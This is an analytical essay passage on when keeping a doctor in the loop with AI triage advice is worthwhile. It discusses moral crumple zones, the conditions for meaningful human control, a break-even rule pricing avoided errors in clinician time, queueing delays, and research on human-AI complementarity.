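Keeping a person involved may also protect the wrong party. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents and their media coverage, and uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system while the nearest operator takes the impact, according to a summary from the ethnography organisation EPIC. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, whom US regulations and courts hold responsible even if they had only partial control.

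A doctor who approves 98% of recommendations may be there mainly to take complaints that should go to the manufacturer or the hospital. This is a serious problem for the argument that a hospital should keep a doctor involved so that someone can answer for decisions. *Who is controlling whom?*, which is about AI in security, calls such people "moral scapegoats" and describes their position as a possible "moral price" of better decisions. They are usually not the people who chose the system.

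The objection has less force if the doctor has real control. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* divides meaningful control into understanding, time and the capacity to intervene. Each can fail separately, so a design that provides only one of them is not enough:

- **Understanding** suffers when the system is opaque. The doctor needs to know what a recommendation rests on and how the machine tends to go wrong, and needs some information that doesn't come from the machine.
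- **Time** runs out when there are too many cases. In the earlier invented example, weighing the advice took 188 seconds per patient, so one doctor could do this for about 19 patients an hour. If 40 arrive, the doctor has 90 seconds for each, which is enough to accept the advice but not to weigh it.
- **Capacity to intervene** is worth little once an action is irreversible. A doctor needs a practical way to stop the machine before it commits the bed, and must be free to use it without having to defend every delay.

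Even then, the doctor should answer only for what they could understand and change. Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly where their responsibility ends. In a hospital, the manufacturer could answer for wrong survival estimates, managers for the guidelines and staffing, and the doctor for the choice between the two patients. Douer and Meyer suggest regularly telling people how accurate they and the machine are, and how much they contribute. If a doctor contributed almost nothing, the hospital could redesign the job or stop presenting the doctor as the one in control.

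*Who is controlling whom?* also considers reversing the roles, so that a person acts and an AI oversees them. In triage, the doctor would choose a patient for the last bed, and the machine would issue a warning only if it detected a likely mistake. This keeps the doctor closely tied to the decision and adds reading time only when there is a warning. But the doctor would still do all the work of a manual decision, and if they gave way to every warning, the machine would decide the disputed cases.

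## When the extra time is worth spending

A doctor who spends time on a machine's advice has less time for other patients. To decide whether that time is justified, a hospital has to compare the improvement in decisions with the effect on those other patients.

### The break-even rule

The comparison takes a single division:

Price of an avoided error = extra human time / wrong decisions avoided

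- **Extra human time** is the time people spend when they cooperate with the machine, minus the time they would spend under the alternative. It includes reading and checking advice, and a share of the work of instructing the machine.
- **Wrong decisions avoided** is the number of wrong decisions under the alternative, minus the number under cooperation, judged by whatever standard the hospital uses.
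- **The alternative** is either manual decisions or full automation, and each gives its own price.

Combining machine advice with human judgement is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than the extra time needed to avoid it. Avoiding an error is worth ten minutes if the hospital would give up ten minutes of a doctor's other work to do so.

The numbers below are invented and cover 100 cases:

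| | Time per case | Total human time | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual decisions | 60 seconds | 100 minutes | 30 |
| Full automation | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Machine advice | 75 seconds | 125 minutes | 20 |

Advice takes 25 more minutes than manual decisions and avoids 10 errors, which is 2.5 minutes per error avoided. It takes 125 more minutes than full automation and avoids 5 errors, which is 25 minutes per error avoided. A hospital willing to spend up to ten minutes to avoid an error should therefore prefer advice to manual decisions, but automation to both. The comparison with manual decisions matters only if the hospital can't or won't automate, because manual decisions here take longer than automation and lead to more errors.

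The price of 25 minutes is an average over very different cases. Suppose that 70 of the cases are easy and 30 are hard, and that advice helps only with the hard ones:

| | Wrong with automation | Wrong with advice | Time with advice | Price per avoided error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 easy cases | 7 | 7 | 87.5 minutes | None avoided |
| 30 hard cases | 18 | 13 | 37.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

If the machine decides the easy cases and the doctor uses advice only for the hard ones, there are still 20 errors in total, but the doctor spends 37.5 minutes instead of 125. The hospital that values an avoided error at ten minutes should now choose cooperation. This assumes that the machine can sort the cases correctly and that a hard case takes no longer than an easy one. If each hard case took three minutes, the doctor would spend 18 minutes per avoided error, and the hospital should choose automation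 again.

Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with alien puzzles is one of the few with the timings needed to calculate how much time each extra point takes. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice took 11 seconds longer per puzzle than unaided people and scored 0.25 points more, so each extra point took 44 seconds. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 0.70, only 0.06 less than these people scored, and taken no time. Compared with that, each extra point took about 15 minutes. The same calculation isn't possible for the triage experiment, which measured guideline compliance but not decision time.

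### How often cooperation beats both alternatives

If people with machine advice make more errors than the machine alone, no amount of extra human time is worth spending. Suppose that doctors with advice made 27 errors instead of 20. They would spend 125 minutes and make two more errors than the machine alone. Dividing the time by the number of errors avoided would give −62.5 minutes per error, which could be misread as a time saving.

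A small trial could easily miss a fall in the error rate from 25% to 20%. With 100 separate cases in each arrangement, a result of 25 errors without advice and 20 with it is compatible with anything from about 7 more errors with advice to 17 fewer. A hospital would need roughly 1,100 cases in each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points.

Combinations of people and machines often do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly on tasks with no moral content. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat both partners in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%), though some of those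 wins will have been due to chance.

The result depended heavily on who was better alone. When the AI was, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 standard deviations. When people were, the combination beat them by 0.46. One of the experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

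People and the AI together made four more errors per 100 hotel reviews than the AI alone, so the people's time was wasted. When the task was identifying birds, the combination made nine fewer errors per 100 than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove an exact condition for complementarity, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. The condition applies to the harder case, in which the AI is more accurate than the person. Assuming that any answer the two agree on becomes the final decision, the person must be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times and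 were right 202 times (46%). They were 76% accurate alone and 77% with the AI, which was 80% accurate alone. Complementarity appeared in three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, and in all three the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with.

More capable AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether automation would have done better. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI tended to have better results,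 but they may have differed in other ways.

For deciding who gets the last bed, the pattern favours cooperation if doctors are better at resolving conflicts of values and automation if machines are. There is no agreed standard for judging which is better.

### Using advice only where it pays

Several studies have looked for the best arrangement for each case, and they seldom recommend advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions improved performance when the AI was confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain.

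The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. (*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in theory how this second mistake can make people decide worse with advice than without it.) The researchers weighed diagnostic quality against the cost of the radiologists' time, using a range of values for how much a better diagnosis is worth. Most patients were best left to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

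*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses data from the same line of research and assigns a cost to involving a radiologist. When that cost was zero, choosing the arrangement case by case scored 0.025 higher than the best single arrangement, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the cost rose, the policy shifted towards using the AI alone.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's assessment of those remaining cases added almost nothing. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best form of collaboration would be only negligibly better than full automation. A better machine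 leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so each one they find takes more of their time.

A hospital can also build the break-even rule into the adviser. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, describe software that sees the expert's own decision first and shows contradicting advice only if it is likely to be worth the trouble. If there are two options and all errors are equally bad, their formula simplifies to showing the advice when

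a × V × (2q − 1) > α

- a is the probability that the doctor accepts the advice
- V is the cost of a wrong decision
- q is the probability that the advice is right, given that it contradicts the doctor
- α is the cost of working through one disagreement

Suppose that a wrong decision is as bad as losing 20 minutes of the doctor's time, and that each disagreement with the software takes one minute. If the doctor accepts half of the advice that contradicts them, the software should show such advice when it has more than a 55% chance of being right. If the doctor accepts only one piece in ten, the threshold rises to 75%, because the disagreement still takes a minute but the advice is less likely to change the decision. In simulations based on real data, advisers that were selective in this way added more value than advisers built only for accuracy. This calculation leaves out the time spent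 reading advice that agrees with the doctor, which is small for a one-line recommendation but not for a page of reasons.

A doctor's break-even point may be lower than the hospital's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to a machine, or hand it over and check the result. In its main numerical example, an error matters almost twice as much to the institution as to the worker, while the worker's effort matters only 30% as much. With those numbers, the institution would accept about six times as much effort per avoided error as the worker would. Some workers therefore stop checking because it isn't worth the effort to them, even if they have no automation bias. The change can also be abrupt, since a worker who is only slightly worse at spotting errors may do best by not checking at all.

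### What waiting adds to the price

The calculation so far includes only the doctor's time, but advice can also make patients wait longer. Suppose the 100 patients in the invented example arrive one every 70 seconds. Without advice, the doctor takes 60 seconds per decision and keeps up. With advice, each decision takes 75 seconds, so the doctor falls another 5 seconds behind with every patient. The second patient waits 5 seconds, the third waits 10, and the hundredth waits 495 seconds, or over eight minutes, before the doctor opens the record.

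The patients wait almost seven hours in total. Compared with deciding manually, using advice takes an extra 2.5 minutes of the doctor's time and 41 minutes of patients' time for each error avoided. Real patients also arrive irregularly. If they arrived at random at the same average rate, they would eventually wait about three minutes each even for manual decisions. With advice, the queue would keep growing until arrivals slowed down.

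Delay can itself be a moral harm. A patient who deteriorates in the queue may be as badly off as one who got the wrong care, even if the doctor eventually makes the right decision. Delay is also unfair, because earlier patients get more careful decisions while later ones, who may be sicker and weren't asked, wait longer. While the doctor is thinking, the patients in the queue are in effect getting no treatment, a choice the doctor might never defend if someone proposed it openly.

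How much the wait matters depends on the patient, since eight minutes makes little difference to someone with a sprained wrist. One way to account for it is to count serious harm from waiting as an error. If three of the 100 patients deteriorated because of the queue, advice would avoid only seven errors compared with manual decisions, and the extra time per error avoided would rise from 2.5 to 3.6 minutes. Compared with an automated system that makes no one wait, advice would avoid only two errors, and the extra time for each would rise from 25 to 62.5 minutes.

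Small changes can remove the queue. The doctor would keep up with regular arrivals by using advice for at most two-thirds of the patients and deciding the rest without it. If the machine decided the easy cases, the doctor would be busy less than a third of the time.

Advice need not make queues longer in practice either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large hospital system that introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The average time per scan stayed at 3.6 hours, which presumably includes waiting, while the number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. The paper attributes this to a better workflow, but other changes over the twelve years of data may have helped. It leaves the effects on patients' health to later work.

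### Decisions too fast for people

Some decisions can't wait even a few seconds. Conitzer (2023), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, gives the example of a self-driving car with an accident happening just ahead. The car can brake hard, at some risk to its occupants, or swerve and perhaps hit the car in the next lane. Handing control to an occupant who has not been following the traffic would do little good. There is no break-even point here, because a person can't avoid any errors in the time available.

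This supports automation only if the car should be on the road at all, and Conitzer acknowledges that some people would rather avoid such situations. Conitzer also warns that when nobody has time to review a decision, there is no inherent limit on how bad the consequences can be. People can still use their moral judgement beforehand to decide what the car should do. Triage decisions rarely have to be made this quickly.

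### Should a more reliable machine be subordinate to a person?

Even when a person has time to decide, the machine may make fewer mistakes. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, ask whether it then makes sense to give the person the final say. The usual justification is that only people can weigh moral reasons and answer for the result. Söffker and Shyshova point out that people also choose a machine's criteria and training data, so its decisions also involve human judgement.

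The paper supports its case with an experiment in which people had a few seconds to identify objects in road traffic. People alone made errors in 22% of cases, and the paper gives an error rate of 11% for the AI alone. When the AI marked objects first and people checked them, the error rate was 20%. When people answered first and the AI then questioned their answers, it was 32%. (One table in the paper appears to swap these last two figures, but the detailed counts make the order clear.) Taken at face value, these figures show that involving people nearly doubled the AI's error rate in the first arrangement and nearly tripled it in the second.

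However, the AI's 11% figure comes from a standard accuracy score for image-recognition software, and it doesn't match the counts. When the AI went first, people accepted 295 of its wrong answers and correctly changed another 496, out of 3,390. If those labels mean what they seem to, the AI was wrong at least 23% of the time, and people did slightly better.

A better experiment of this kind could settle who should identify cyclists, because there is a fact about whether a cyclist is there, but not who should allocate the last hospital bed. A machine may well predict survival more reliably than the doctor, in which case the doctor should rarely overrule its predictions. But the allocation also depends on whether youth should outweigh fitness, and predicting survival well doesn't make the machine more reliable on that question.

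### Can a moral error have a price?

A hospital can often apply the break-even rule even if nobody can say how many minutes a moral error is worth. Using advice only for the hard cases took 7.5 extra minutes per avoided error, so the hospital needs to know only whether avoiding an error is worth more than that. Two people could value avoiding a wrongly refused bed at 20 minutes and 20 hours and still agree to spend the time.

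A hospital implicitly puts a price on better decisions whenever it decides how many doctors to put on a shift, so it can't avoid the problem by refusing to name one. Wolczynski and colleagues mention that having two radiologists read every image improves accuracy, but that US hospitals have not widely adopted the practice because of concerns about its cost.

This reply works only when the time needed to avoid an error is much more or much less than people think avoiding it is worth. Some people would spend 25 minutes to avoid a mistaken choice between the ward and home treatment, and others would not. They can then see from the calculation exactly what they disagree about, but not who is right.

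Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose that advice avoids eight minor errors, such as an unnecessary night on the ward, but causes three grave ones, such as a wrongly refused intensive-care bed. The total falls by five, but if one grave error is worse than about 2.7 minor ones, the advice does net harm, even without counting the extra time. Conversely, Vaccaro and colleagues note in their 2024 analysis that people may be worth involving even where AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very serious errors. Doctors who make 27 errors might be preferable to a machine that makes 25, if the machine's errors include two needless deaths and the doctors' include none.

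Giving each kind of error a weight deals with this only if people roughly agree on the weights, and it fails completely when they disagree about which decisions are wrong. Advice that favours the 30-year-old might avoid five errors in 100 cases according to someone who puts youth first, but add five according to someone who puts fitness first. No threshold helps, because the two can't agree whether there is any gain to justify the extra time. A hospital can still apply the rule to mistakes that both sides recognise, such as misreading a patient's record or treating two identical patients differently.

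Finally, some people believe that no benefit can justify certain wrongs. They would say a hospital must not refuse patients care because of their ethnicity, however many hours that would save. The hospital can respect this by ruling out any arrangement that discriminates and comparing how much time the others take. This is straightforward when a machine has an explicit rule against some group. It is much harder when every arrangement, including a tired doctor deciding alone, carries some risk of discrimination, because the hospital must then decide how much time to spend on reducing that risk.
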